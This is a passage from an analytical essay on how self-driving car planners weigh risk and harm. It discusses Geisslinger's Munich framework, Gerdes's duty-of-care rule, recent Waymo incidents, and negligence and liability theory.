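Here *m* and *v* are the masses and speeds of the two parties, A and B, α is the angle between their directions of travel, and *s* is their relative speed. Because of the fraction, the lighter party's velocity changes more. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. If two such cars meet head-on at 15 metres per second each, each car's velocity changes by 15. If one of them meets a truck ten times its mass at the same speeds, the car's velocity changes by about 27 and the truck's by less than 3.

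A second formula turns this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

$$H = \frac{e^{z}}{1 + e^{z}}, \qquad z = c_{\text{area}} + c_1 \Delta v - c_0$$

The result is an estimate of the probability that the person suffers a serious injury or worse. It follows an S-shaped curve, low for gentle impacts and close to 1 for violent ones. The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The constant *c*_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. In the records, a crash on the driver's side looks worse than the same crash on the other side because the driver's seat is occupied more often than the other seats, so the researchers gave both sides the same value.

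The formula leaves out age, sex and damage to property. Geisslinger and colleagues excluded them deliberately, in line with the advice of ethics committees. The scale does not cover harm to animals either, so the planner gives weight to hitting an animal only if the collision could injure a person.

A path lasts several seconds, and the planner calculates a risk for each moment. Adding those risks would count the same possible crash many times, so the planner keeps only the highest one for each person.

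### Four ways to add up risk

The planner now has a list of risks for each path, one for every road user, and must turn the list into a single cost. It does so with a weighted sum. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his doctoral dissertation, writes it as:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n} J_R$$

*J*_B is the average risk across all *n* road users. *J*_E measures inequality, as the average difference between any two people's risks. *J*_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on that path, however unlikely. Because it ignores probability, it would normally be much larger than the other terms, so Geisslinger raises it to a power that shrinks it to a similar size. *J*_R accounts for people's responsibility for the danger they are in. The weights *w* therefore apply to principles for sharing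 out risk, while the harm formula weights the outcomes.

Geisslinger uses three imaginary choices to show why one principle is not enough. In one, the first manoeuvre gives one person a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 1, the greatest possible, and leaves another person safe. The second gives both people a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6. A planner that minimised only the average risk would put all the risk on one person, because the average would then be 0.25 rather than 0.30. A planner that minimised only the difference in risk between people would do worse. It would inflict the greatest possible harm on two people with certainty rather than give one of them a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 0.1, because the first option exposes both to the same risk.

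A planner that looked only at the greatest harm would injure two people for certain, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5, to spare each of them a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 1. Geisslinger thinks many people would prefer to take the chance, since the average risk is slightly lower. His combined formula, however, also picks the certain injuries. With equal weights and no shrinking of the greatest harm, they cost about 0.42 and the gamble costs 0.50. The ranking stays the same with the average weights from his online survey of 247 people, which were 53.5 per cent for average risk, 34.7 per cent for greatest harm and 11.7 per cent for equality. (It isn't obvious that the formula is wrong here. Plenty of people might prefer a certain moderate injury to an even chance of the worst one.)

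In the case of the child on the two-lane road, the principles mostly favour swerving. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the harm to the child if the car hit her would be 0.5, and that a head-on crash would cause the same harm to each of the car's one passenger and the oncoming driver. With the earlier probabilities, the average risk is 0.1 for braking and 0.015 for swerving. The average difference between two people's risks is 0.2 for braking and 0.01 for swerving. The greatest possible harm is 0.5 either way, so the planner swerves because the other two measures are lower.

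With a dog in the lane, braking puts nobody at risk, while swerving could injure two people. The term for greatest harm would be the same for a one-in-a-million chance of a head-on crash as for a certain one. Strict rankings have a similar problem, because a tiny probability could override everything ranked below it. Here the other terms can outweigh the greatest-harm term because its weight is finite, but it still biases the planner against any path with even a slight chance of a terrible outcome.

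According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the design takes some of the principles out of context and that these principles can oppose each other. The objection about context has some merit. The greatest-harm term goes back to the political philosopher John Rawls, who was writing about the basic institutions of a society, which people live under for their whole lives, whereas a swerve is over in two seconds. The conflict between principles is a less serious problem because a weighted sum is a way to decide when considerations conflict, though it does mean that the choice of weights can settle the outcome.

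### A discount for causing the danger

The responsibility term gives less weight to risks to people who brought those risks on themselves. Each road user has a number *r*, from 0 up to but not including 1, and the planner multiplies that person's risk by 1 − *r* in the average. If *r* is 0.3, the risk counts at 70 per cent of its full value.

The planner decides who is responsible by mapping the area each road user could physically reach while obeying the traffic rules. If a cyclist can collide with the car only by leaving that area, for example by riding through a red light, the planner treats the cyclist as responsible. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility because their vehicles are heavy and fast. A driver who runs into the back of another vehicle would usually be responsible too.

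If an allowance like this were large enough, the car would favor a path more as it became more dangerous for the responsible person, and would aim for rule-breakers. Geisslinger prevents this by tying the size of the allowance to the weight on average risk and keeping *r* below 1. Extra risk to a responsible person then still raises the average-risk term, although the inequality term can fall when a safer person's risk rises.

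The child who runs out onto a road where cars have priority would probably get a discount. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a careless pedestrian is different from someone running for their life, and that a planner will have limited information to tell them apart. They leave the size of the discounts to later research. In the worked example with outcome weights, the discount would hardly matter, because even a 98 per cent cut would leave the child at 400, above the turning point of 364. It could change the decision when the risks to the child and to the people in the oncoming car are closer.

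### A ceiling on risk

Before the planner compares costs, it checks each path against a maximum acceptable risk. If at least one path keeps everyone's risk below that maximum, the planner discards every path that doesn't. In an example from Geisslinger and colleagues, a car behind some cyclists stays there if overtaking would exceed the maximum, however much time it would save.

The planner chooses among the remaining paths by weighing risk against progress and comfort. If every path exceeds the ceiling, it ignores progress and comfort and compares the paths on risk alone. That would almost certainly happen on the two-lane road, where every option leaves someone in serious danger. This resembles Gerdes and Thornton's soft constraints, but here the planner still has a detailed way to choose when it can't satisfy the constraint.

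The ceiling on risk can't be zero, or the car would never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Geisslinger and colleagues compare setting the ceiling to setting a speed limit, where governments already accept some risk in exchange for mobility. They suggest starting from the safety of human drivers, though they expect people to demand more of machines, and they don't set a value. The value also affects ordinary trips, because below the ceiling a smoother or quicker ride can still outweigh a slightly higher risk to a pedestrian.

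### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for comparing planning software. Some are recordings of real traffic, and researchers built others by hand to be dangerous. The team compared its "ethical" planner, which weighted the principles equally, against a "selfish" one that counted only the risk to the car itself and a standard one that ignored risk.

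Most of the risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that accounted for risk did better than the standard one for every group. The ethical planner kept the car about as safe as the selfish planner did, while other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced clearly lower risks. It shifted some risk from them to the car, but it reduced their risk by more than it raised the car's.

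The result partly follows from the design, because the planner minimises the same estimate of risk that the researchers then measured. The advantage was smaller in simulated crashes, which are a more independent test. The total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

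The other vehicles in the simulation followed fixed paths and never reacted to the test car, so a vehicle behind it would drive into it where a human driver would have braked. Because only the test car could avoid a collision, the researchers left out the responsibility principle. The scenarios are also much harder than normal driving. Geisslinger notes that the winning planners in a 2023 competition on the same platform solved only 36 to 50 per cent of the problems. The tests can be used to compare planners, but not to predict how many people a fleet would injure.

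*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (Wei and Wang, 2023) tests the planner again in 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, alongside a modified version. The modified version adds another penalty for high total risk and changes the network that predicts other people's movements. It completed 78 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 71 per cent for the original, and reduced total harm from 22.35 to 18.16 on the paper's scale. But harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users was 11 per cent higher, at 3.45 compared with 3.11.

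In Wei and Wang's results, the total improved by almost a fifth, but the people with the least protection did worse. The equality and greatest-harm terms are supposed to prevent this, and both were still in the formula, so including a principle does not guarantee that it will outweigh the others. Wei and Wang suspect that they put too much weight on the new cost. However, they changed the predictor at the same time, so their figures don't show how much of either result came from the weights.

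Researchers have also moved these costs from planning into training, as in the "ethical" mode of *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. Wei and Wang (2024), in *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic Scenarios*, use the Munich harm formula and three similar costs, equally weighted, to train a network that predicts traffic. An engineer can change a weight in Geisslinger's planner and see the effect on the next run, but generally has to retrain a network to see the effect of changing a weight used in its training.

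### Whose risk the car counts

A car that passes a slower vehicle and cuts in front of it may be sure of its own path, but the other driver, who couldn't see it in the blind spot, can't be sure what it will do. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, by four engineers in the Netherlands and Germany, presents a planner based on this difference. They argue that risk can differ between two road users because one would suffer more in a collision or knows less about what the other will do.

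They fault Geisslinger's planner for ignoring both differences. The objection about injuries seems unfair, since his harm formula gives the pedestrian in the earlier example twenty times the car's change in velocity. The objection about knowledge is stronger, because his planner estimates the car's uncertainty about other people but not their uncertainty about the car.

The new planner can minimise any one of three costs. The egoistic cost is the average risk of a collision from the car's point of view. The altruistic cost is the average from the other road users' points of view, as far as the car can estimate them. The collective cost is halfway between the two. In each case, the planner also tries to stay close to its intended route and speed.

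The engineers ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merges and 65 recorded on a highway in the United States. They simulated each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two. For each set of three runs, they assumed in turn that other road users had a good, moderate or poor idea of what the car was about to do.

Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic cost, which gives the car's own passengers no weight, produced the highest total risk. It exposed the car to much more risk than the collective cost did, without consistently making other people much safer. Giving passengers no weight is therefore a poor way to protect everyone else, at least in these scenarios.

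The cars also behaved differently. In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic car went before the approaching traffic reached the junction, while the collective and altruistic cars stopped and let a vehicle pass. When the collective car had to merge, it took a narrow gap if the other drivers could predict its movements well. If they couldn't, it slowed down and waited for a larger gap. Despite its consideration for others, the collective car travelled slightly further on average than the egoistic car in the merging scenarios with well-informed drivers.

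The engineers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. A real car would have to guess whether the driver ahead had checked the mirror. As in the Munich tests, the other vehicles never reacted to the car, so the simulations could not show whether a considerate manoeuvre would have changed the other drivers' behaviour.

They also reused the Munich prediction network and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident about the first moments of a prediction. Those moments matter most when a child is already in the lane. When a prediction required an implausible acceleration, they replaced it with one that assumed the vehicle would keep its speed and rate of turn. Every planner in this family multiplies harm by probabilities from such a network, so an error in those probabilities can change the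 planner's choice even if everyone agrees on the weights.

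## Brake and involve no one else

Chris Gerdes, whose 2016 hierarchy put pedestrians ahead of vehicles, later argued that a car should not compare the people it might hit. He developed this view with colleagues at Ford and explains it in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). The car should do all it can to avoid whoever is in its way without endangering anyone who was not already involved, so it needs no weights for children or oncoming drivers.

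### Gerdes's argument

Gerdes starts from existing driving law, which includes the traffic code, appeal-court decisions and the instructions judges give to juries. He sees this law as a social contract that has developed over more than a century of driving. Its core is a duty of care that every driver owes other road users. Drivers fulfil this duty by obeying the traffic laws, except when they must break one to avoid a collision.

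A self-driving car may therefore cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nothing is coming. It may not speed just because other drivers do, although some in the industry defend this as "naturalistic" driving. This rule is stricter than the position Gerdes took with Thornton in 2016. They treated most traffic laws as factors to weigh rather than strict limits, and wanted cars to pass double-parked vans as people do. Taken literally, the later rule would keep the car waiting behind the van, because stopping also avoids a collision.

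Gerdes reasons that if the car keeps its duty to everyone, it will collide only when another road user breaches their own duty or something else goes wrong, such as a mechanical failure or a falling tree. If a driver runs a red light, the car still owes that driver care and must use its full physical capabilities to avoid a collision. But it owes the same care to everyone else, so it can't save that driver by steering into another who is obeying the law. Gerdes would resolve the conflict with the person who created it, "without bringing other people into it".

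He defends this last step partly as a matter of fairness, since people who follow the rules of the road expect to travel safely. He also doubts that software can know how other people will react or how badly a given impact will hurt them, and he calls an instant utilitarian calculation "practically impossible". That is too strong, because Geisslinger's planner does a calculation of this kind for every path, at least in simulation. But the Munich network's overconfident predictions support Gerdes's doubts about whether the results are reliable enough to justify steering at a stranger.

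Gerdes's rule also limits the damage from some mistakes. If a car decides by weighing outcomes, a classifier that gives every squirrel a 2 per cent chance of being a child can send it into the path of oncoming traffic. Under Gerdes's rule, the same error makes the car brake too hard in its own lane, and the oncoming driver is no worse off.

Gerdes accepts that the industry is not "programming for trolley car problems", but thinks it is still fair to ask what a car would do in one. The car will do something, whether an engineer designed that behaviour or it emerged from other rules. His own rules start to resemble RSS, with a safe following distance and a "reasonable and prudent speed". In 2023, Ford was using the work to develop requirements for automated vehicles.

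### Back on the two-lane road

Suppose the child runs out while a car is coming the other way. Gerdes's car brakes as hard as its tyres allow and moves to the edge of its lane if that helps, but it doesn't cross the line. With the invented probabilities from the worked example, it has a 0.4 chance of hitting the child. Swerving across the line would cut that to 0.05 but add a 0.02 chance of a head-on crash. In a hundred such encounters, the car would hit about 35 more children than if it swerved, and avoid about two head-on crashes. The rule would look better with some other numbers, but the car would stay in its lane whatever the numbers were, as long as crossing would breach the duty to the oncoming driver.

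If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses into it. The lane counts as empty if the car can see enough clear road to cross without forcing anyone to react. Two cars travelling towards each other at 20 metres per second close the gap between them at 40 metres per second, so the gap shrinks by 120 metres if the car spends three seconds on the wrong side of the road. The car must therefore see well over 120 metres of clear road, which it often can't do on a bend.

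Hardly anyone would call it a breach of duty to accept a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a head-on crash to save a child, but accepting a one-in-fifty chance probably is one. Engineers have to set a limit somewhere between the two, much like the Munich planner's ceiling on risk. A single limit is far simpler than a full set of weights, but it lets the car take the same risk for a squirrel as for a child. Separate limits would fix this, but to set them engineers would have to compare outcomes again.

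Gerdes discusses only people. A dog has no duties on the road, and whether anyone owes it care for its own sake depends on the moral standing of animals. When traffic is coming, his rule keeps the car in its lane for all three obstacles. Lemley and Casey would disagree with him mainly about the child. When the oncoming lane is clear, swerving for the dog is easy to defend because it avoids a collision at almost no risk to anyone.

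Braking can involve other people too. An emergency stop for a squirrel may injure a passenger or cause the driver behind to hit the car. That driver should have left more room, but on Gerdes's own premise the car still owes care to people who break their duties. So it should brake gently for the squirrel and hard for the child, which means somebody has decided how much risk to the driver behind is acceptable to save a squirrel and how much to save a child.

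### When nobody is at fault

A five-year-old can't judge traffic, so although she is "the person who created the conflict", she can hardly be blamed for it. Gerdes could drop the blame and rely only on the claim that the oncoming driver was never part of the danger. That would also explain why the car must still try so hard to save her.

His argument is weaker when the emergency comes from a falling tree or failed brakes. Suppose the brakes fail while five people are crossing legally ahead and one person is standing on the shoulder. Nobody has broken a duty, and the car will hit someone whichever way it steers. In Philippa Foot's original trolley case of 1967, the driver of the runaway tram had to choose. Foot thought it clear that the driver should steer towards the track with one worker, because the driver would kill somebody either way and should do the least injury possible. Thomson later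 gave the choice to a bystander, but a self-driving car is in the driver's position.

In *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, the philosopher Kevin Ladd (2021) complains that popular discussion has forgotten the purpose of Foot's trolley case. He argues that it is not strictly a moral dilemma and that Foot never meant it as one. She was asking why steering towards the one person seems right when killing one to save several seems wrong in other cases. For the road, Gerdes answers that the one was obeying the rules, but that doesn't help when the five were obeying them too.

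He could still tell the car to stay in its lane, because other people can predict that and get out of the way. This is a good practical reason, especially when the oncoming driver may also be about to swerve, but it is weaker when five people are in the lane and have no time to move.

### Whether cars meet dilemmas at all

Other sceptics think the problem hardly arises. In August 2026, Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reported the views of David Twohig, whom the French motoring site describes as an expert who has worked for Waymo. According to Caradisiac, Twohig regards the trolley problem as a myth, because in theory a self-driving car could never find itself unable to prevent an accident. The site adds its own doubt: "Vraiment ?" ("Really?")

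Philosophers and engineers had already made more careful versions of this argument. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich argues that trolley cases assume the car has too little control to avoid a crash but enough to choose a victim, and that these assumptions are in tension. He would rather study everyday situations, such as a car approaching a crossing with a limited view. Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) that such dilemmas are too contrived to guide engineering or policy.

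Suppose a car can brake or turn at 8 metres per second squared and must move 2 metres sideways to miss a child. At 20 metres per second, it needs 25 metres to stop but only about 14 to steer around her, ignoring reaction time, which adds the same distance to both. If she appears more than 25 metres ahead, the car can stop, and if she appears less than 14 metres ahead, it hits her whatever it does. The car has a real choice only if she appears between those distances, a range of about 11 metres that it covers in about half a second.

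Below about 25 mph, the gap disappears, because the car can stop in a shorter distance than it needs to steer around her. That speed is lower if the car has less far to move sideways or the road is slippery, but the sceptics are broadly right about slow city streets. On the two-lane road at 45 mph, the choice is rare, but a large fleet will eventually encounter it, and the software will respond in some way.

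### Seventeen miles per hour near a school

The Santa Monica crash in January 2026 contradicts the claim attributed to Twohig, at least in practice, because the car did not prevent the collision. The crash does fit the narrower claim that cars rarely choose between victims. Stopped vehicles filled the opposite lane, so every approach discussed so far would have made the car brake.

Waymo's defence is that the car braked sooner than a human would have. The company says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, whereas its car had slowed to under 6 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, the human would only have to start braking about a quarter of a second later to produce the whole difference in speed.

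But the "same situation" includes the same approach speed, about 17 mph. If a human driver takes 0.8 seconds to react at that speed, the car travels 6.1 metres before braking and has 1.2 metres left, so it hits her at 14 mph. At 13.5 mph, the car travels 4.8 metres before braking and has 2.4 metres left, just enough to stop. By this rough estimate, a human who approached 3.5 mph more slowly would not have hit her, despite the slower reaction.

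Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who reconstructed the Cruise crash, objected in Axios' *Robot vs. human* that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route. He noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wants Waymo to release the video so people can see what the child was doing before she emerged.

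Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports preliminary police information that the student crossed outside a crosswalk and away from a crossing guard on duty. According to Gerdes, the car still had to do everything it could to avoid hitting her, and it seems to have done so once it detected her. Whether it had met its duty before then depends on whether 17 mph was prudent.

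Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, thinks the car was probably speeding in the 15 mph zone that ended about 40 feet before the crash. The published facts don't establish that. The car had recently turned a corner, and it could have sped up gently from 15 to 17 mph over most of those 40 feet.

NHTSA is examining how the software should behave around schools, whether it obeys posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. It asked Waymo how often each car had driven through a school zone, how the software detects children and groups of children, and for video of the 30 seconds before contact. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The NTSB is separately investigating the probable cause and intends to issue safety recommendations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety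 Violations* (2026) mentioned the NHTSA inquiry on 9 November 2026 but reported no outcome, and neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion since.

That article's main subject is a harder test of Gerdes's premise that engineers can program a car to keep its duties. NHTSA had opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because some had passed school buses with flashing red lights, mostly after a software update that should have prevented this. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. If it had hit the student, nobody else would have broken a duty first.

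Waymo has also built a "reference driver" called ReD. *Waymo invente un "conducteur humain virtuel" pour tester ses voitures autonomes* (Servan, 2026) describes it as a simulation of a careful human whose reflexes the company can compare with those of its cars. For Koopman's purposes, the simulated driver would also have to slow down before a child appears.

### How slow is slow enough

A car could stop for every child who runs out if it drove slowly enough. The table shows the highest speed at which it could stop in time, assuming it reacts in 0.2 seconds and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

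| Distance at which the child appears | Highest speed that still allows a stop | Time to drive a mile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 25 mph | 2.4 minutes |
| 5 metres | 17 mph | 3.6 minutes |
| 3 metres | 12 mph | 4.9 minutes |
| 1 metre | 6 mph | 9.9 minutes |

On many city streets, a child can step out from between parked cars a metre ahead of the bumper. A car that could never hit such a child would take about ten minutes to drive each mile. No robotaxi company offers that, and few passengers would accept it. Whoever sets a higher speed accepts some chance of hitting a child in return for a shorter trip, even if the car brakes perfectly and involves no one else. The duty to brake therefore governs what the car does in the last second, when its speed has already determined much of the danger.

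Gerdes can reply that choosing a speed, like setting a speed limit, means comparing danger with delay, not deciding that one person should be hit instead of another. He also includes a prudent speed in the duty of care. This is a good answer to the charge that his car secretly ranks victims. But engineers must still work out what speed is prudent outside a school at half past eight, when the posted limit may be too high. Courts face the same question in negligence cases, but only after a crash.

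The comparison between people can also return indirectly. If robotaxis become very slow, some passengers will drive themselves instead, and the people they hit will not be the ones the slower robotaxis spared. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, treats human drivers as the "control group" and cites 39,254 traffic deaths in the United States in 2024. If human drivers are the baseline, a rule that makes self-driving cars slower could lead to deaths even if it prevents every collision with those cars. The number of deaths depends on how many passengers switch and how much safer the cars are than human drivers.

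Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objects to this way of thinking. It asks why transport policy should decide whose death is acceptable "instead of just creating a future where no one dies at all". A city can move towards that future with lower speed limits, better sight lines at crossings and fewer cars. These changes would also prevent many hard cases, but the planner still has to drive on the streets as they are.

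### A cat and a dog

Late on 27 October 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco killed KitKat, a cat that lived at a shop on 16th Street. Waymo first said that the cat "darted" under the car as it was pulling away after stopping for passengers (Mission Local, 2025). Witnesses told Mission Local that before that, KitKat had sat in front of the car for about seven seconds.

Security video that Mission Local later obtained shows the cat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds. A woman crouched beside the wheel to coax it out. Seconds after she backed away, the car drove off and ran over the cat, which was heading for the pavement. Waymo said it had left the woman out of its statement to avoid suggesting that she was to blame. It did not answer the site's questions about the witnesses or its request for the car's own video.

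Waiting would have delayed the passengers by a few seconds and put nobody at risk, so the car faced no dilemma. If the software had registered that something might be under the car, even a small weight on a cat would have justified waiting. So would Gerdes's duty to people, because someone had just been crouching by the wheel and might have reached under again. Cummings thinks self-driving cars lack "object permanence" and lose track of whatever their sensors no longer detect. That is an outsider's diagnosis, but it is consistent with the Cruise case, in which the car drove off with a woman underneath it.

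A month later, another Waymo car hit a dog in the city. In KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*, the company describes it as a small, unleashed dog in the roadway. A passenger estimated on Reddit that it weighed 20 to 30 pounds and said it had been rolling around in the street. The city's animal-control agency received an unconfirmed report that a vet had put the dog down.

Neither account covers whether the car braked or whether the opposite lane was clear. Without those facts, nobody outside the company can tell whether the planner rated swerving as more dangerous than hitting the dog, or failed to detect the dog in time. The passenger wasn't sure a human driver would have avoided the dog. But the car drove on while his family screamed and he tapped the screen to try to stop it, and he was sure a human would have responded differently to that.

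## Making the manufacturer pay

Supporters of liability think outsiders don't need to know whether Waymo's planner weighed hitting the dog in San Francisco against swerving. If a company must pay for the harm its cars cause, it has its own reasons to find good weights, and a court only has to decide afterwards how much harm there was and who owes what.

Lemley and Casey illustrate the idea with a red light. One can see the light as a prohibition and the fine as a punishment for anyone the police catch. An economist might see the light as a price: driving through carries a small chance of a modest fine and a somewhat higher chance of a crash, and a driver may decide the trip is worth the risk. In an 1897 essay, the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes imagined a "bad man" who treats all law this way. Such a man cares nothing for right and wrong but would rather not lose money or go to jail.

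Real people are less calculating. Lemley and Casey cite an Ohio case about a fatal motorcycle accident that happened around the time the state widened the damages a bereaved family could claim. The court thought nobody could reasonably expect the change to have affected the defendant's behavior. A car's developers, however, could raise a weight the day after such a change.

### Learned Hand's test

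The usual formula for negligence comes from a 1947 judgment by the American judge Learned Hand, about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. A precaution is required when *B* is less than *P* times *L*, and someone who causes harm by skipping it is negligent.

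In an invented example, slowing down outside a school delays a passenger by ten seconds, worth about 7 cents at $25 an hour. It also lowers the chance of hitting a child by one in 100 million each time the car passes, and hitting a child would cause a loss of $10 million. Multiplying the two gives a *PL* of 10 cents, which is more than 7 cents, so the car should slow down. If the loss were $5 million, *PL* would be 5 cents and the car could keep its speed.

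A planner makes the same comparison if it adds the burden of each manoeuvre to the expected loss:

$$C(m) = B(m) + \sum_i p_i(m)\, L_i$$

Here *B*(*m*) is what manoeuvre *m* costs in time and comfort, and *L*ᵢ is the loss from result *i*, which is simply an outcome weight in dollars. The slower path has the lower total exactly when the extra burden is less than the expected loss it prevents. (Lemley and Casey print the inequality the wrong way round at one point, where they expect robots to do harm only when *B* < *PL*. Harm is worth accepting only when it would cost more than *PL* to prevent.)

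Casey (2017) points out in *Amoral Machines* that engineers had arrived at much the same method. The robotics scholar Noah Goodall had described machines that compare expected costs with expected benefits and act if the benefits exceed the costs by a reasonable margin. But Hand's *L* is the loss to everyone, and a company that maximises profit will count only what it expects to pay. It will replace *L*ᵢ with *q*ᵢ*D*ᵢ, where *D*ᵢ is the damages a court would award and *q*ᵢ is the chance that the company has to pay them. Liability produces good weights only if *q*ᵢ*D*ᵢ is close to the real loss.

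Under negligence, a court applies Hand's test after the crash, and the company pays only if it skipped a precaution whose burden (*B*) was less than the expected harm it would have prevented (*PL*). Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its cars cause even if it was careful. Lemley and Casey note that strict liability moves the comparison of *B* with *PL* from the court to the company, which knows far more about its own software.

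### Harms that never reach a court

The economist Gary Becker dealt with the case where *q* is low because wrongdoers often escape detection. Suppose a harm costs its victims $10,000, but they trace it to the company only one time in four. If damages are $10,000, the company expects to pay $2,500 and won't buy a $5,000 precaution that would prevent the harm. Becker's answer is to set damages at the harm divided by the chance of detection, which here is $40,000. The company then expects to pay $10,000, so the precaution is worth buying.

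This can seem unfair when applied to people. A 10 per cent chance of ten years in prison may deter as well as the certainty of one year, but it ruins a few unlucky offenders. Lemley and Casey think the method may suit robots better, since robots can do the arithmetic and few people will pity them. But someone still has to estimate how many harms go undetected, and programmers have to put the multiplier into the car's code.

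For a car that hits a child, the multiplier should be close to one, because somebody will almost certainly notice. It would be higher for harms that are easier to miss, such as a sudden stop that makes two cars behind it collide. If courts added a penalty where none was needed, the car would become too careful. With triple damages in the school example, it would accept up to 30 cents of delay to prevent 10 cents of expected harm.

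### Five teenagers and one passenger

Casey argues in *Amoral Machines* that expected liability will shape these choices far more than moral philosophy will. In the paper's example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road from behind parked cars. The automated car can't stop in time, so it must either hit them or swerve so sharply that it overturns with its one passenger inside.

If the company is strictly liable, it has to pay for every injury. Five payouts cost more than one, so a company that maximises profit will make the car swerve. If the law instead denies damages to victims whose negligence contributed to the accident, the company would owe the teenagers nothing, because they ran into the road without looking, and the cheapest choice is to hit them. Casey considers the two cases morally identical. If people dislike the second result, they should change the law that made it profitable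 rather than lecture the engineers.

The all-or-nothing rule in the second case is now rare in the United States. Most states instead reduce a careless victim's damages in proportion to the victim's share of the blame, although in many of them a victim whose share exceeds a set limit gets nothing. If all six injuries are equally costly and there is no such limit, the car should swerve unless the teenagers are more than 80 per cent to blame, because five reduced payouts cost less than one full payout only above that share. A small change in how a jury divides the blame could therefore reverse the choice.

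On the two-lane road, a very young child would usually count in full, since courts seldom hold small children negligent. A dog would count for much less, because most American courts treat pets as property and often award little more than the market price. A squirrel would count for nothing, because it has no owner who could sue. A company could therefore take a rough set of weights from tort law, in the order Lemley and Casey suggest, though a mongrel from a shelter would count for almost nothing.

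Casey's everyday example is less convincing. Tesla tied its Autopilot driver-assistance system to the posted speed limit on some roads. Casey points out that each extra mile per hour changes the risk to millions of people, yet nobody expected the company to hire a philosopher. The engineers looked to the law, but they took a rule from it. A true "bad man" would have exceeded the limit wherever the time saved was worth more than the expected fines and damages.

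Casey admits that insurance, consumer psychology and bad publicity also affect what a company pays, but thinks that designing a car around those costs too would make it no more ethical. That seems right, but including those costs makes the theory harder to test, because almost any choice a company makes could have been the profitable one once bad publicity is counted.

### Finding fault without reading the code

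A negligence claim requires proof of fault, and many legal scholars doubted that a court could find fault in millions of lines of software. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, replies that nobody has to search the software. The title adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a court infer negligence from the accident. The rule dates from an English case of 1863, in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. The victim couldn't show what had gone wrong, but the judge held that the accident was itself evidence of negligence.

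A crash involving an automated car is easier to investigate than an accident in a Victorian warehouse because the car records its surroundings in order to drive. Investigators can reconstruct the crash moment by moment, look first for human error, and infer a fault in the machine if they find none. Casey counts at least 120 accidents involving automated vehicles in California between 2014 and September 2018. The car was driving itself in 86 of them. Blame and compensation were settled in all 86, and the automated system was at fault in only two.

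One of Casey's main examples shows that the record can leave room for argument. In December 2017, a Cruise car in San Francisco began to change lanes at 12 mph, then returned to its original lane and clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson for overtaking when it wasn't safe. He sued General Motors the following month. Casey believes this was probably the first US lawsuit to allege that a car had driven itself negligently.

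Casey makes a good case that courts can handle ordinary crashes. Most of the Californian crashes were simple, though, often with a human driver hitting the automated car from behind, and the state relied on reports that manufacturers had to file. When a car brakes in its lane and hits a child, a log can show when it detected her and how hard it braked, but not whether the weight assigned to a head-on crash was too high. A court could ask whether a careful driver would have swerved, but jurors would then have to make the comparison that the engineers found so difficult.

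Negligence law also leaves the victim to bear the loss if a court decides that the car took every required precaution. The company then has no financial reason to look for precautions the court didn't think of. Lemley and Casey add that the standard of care follows what other people do, so it rises slowly and can even fall. They suggest comparing each robot with others of its type and making its manufacturer pay if it performs worse.

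### Twice as safe as a human

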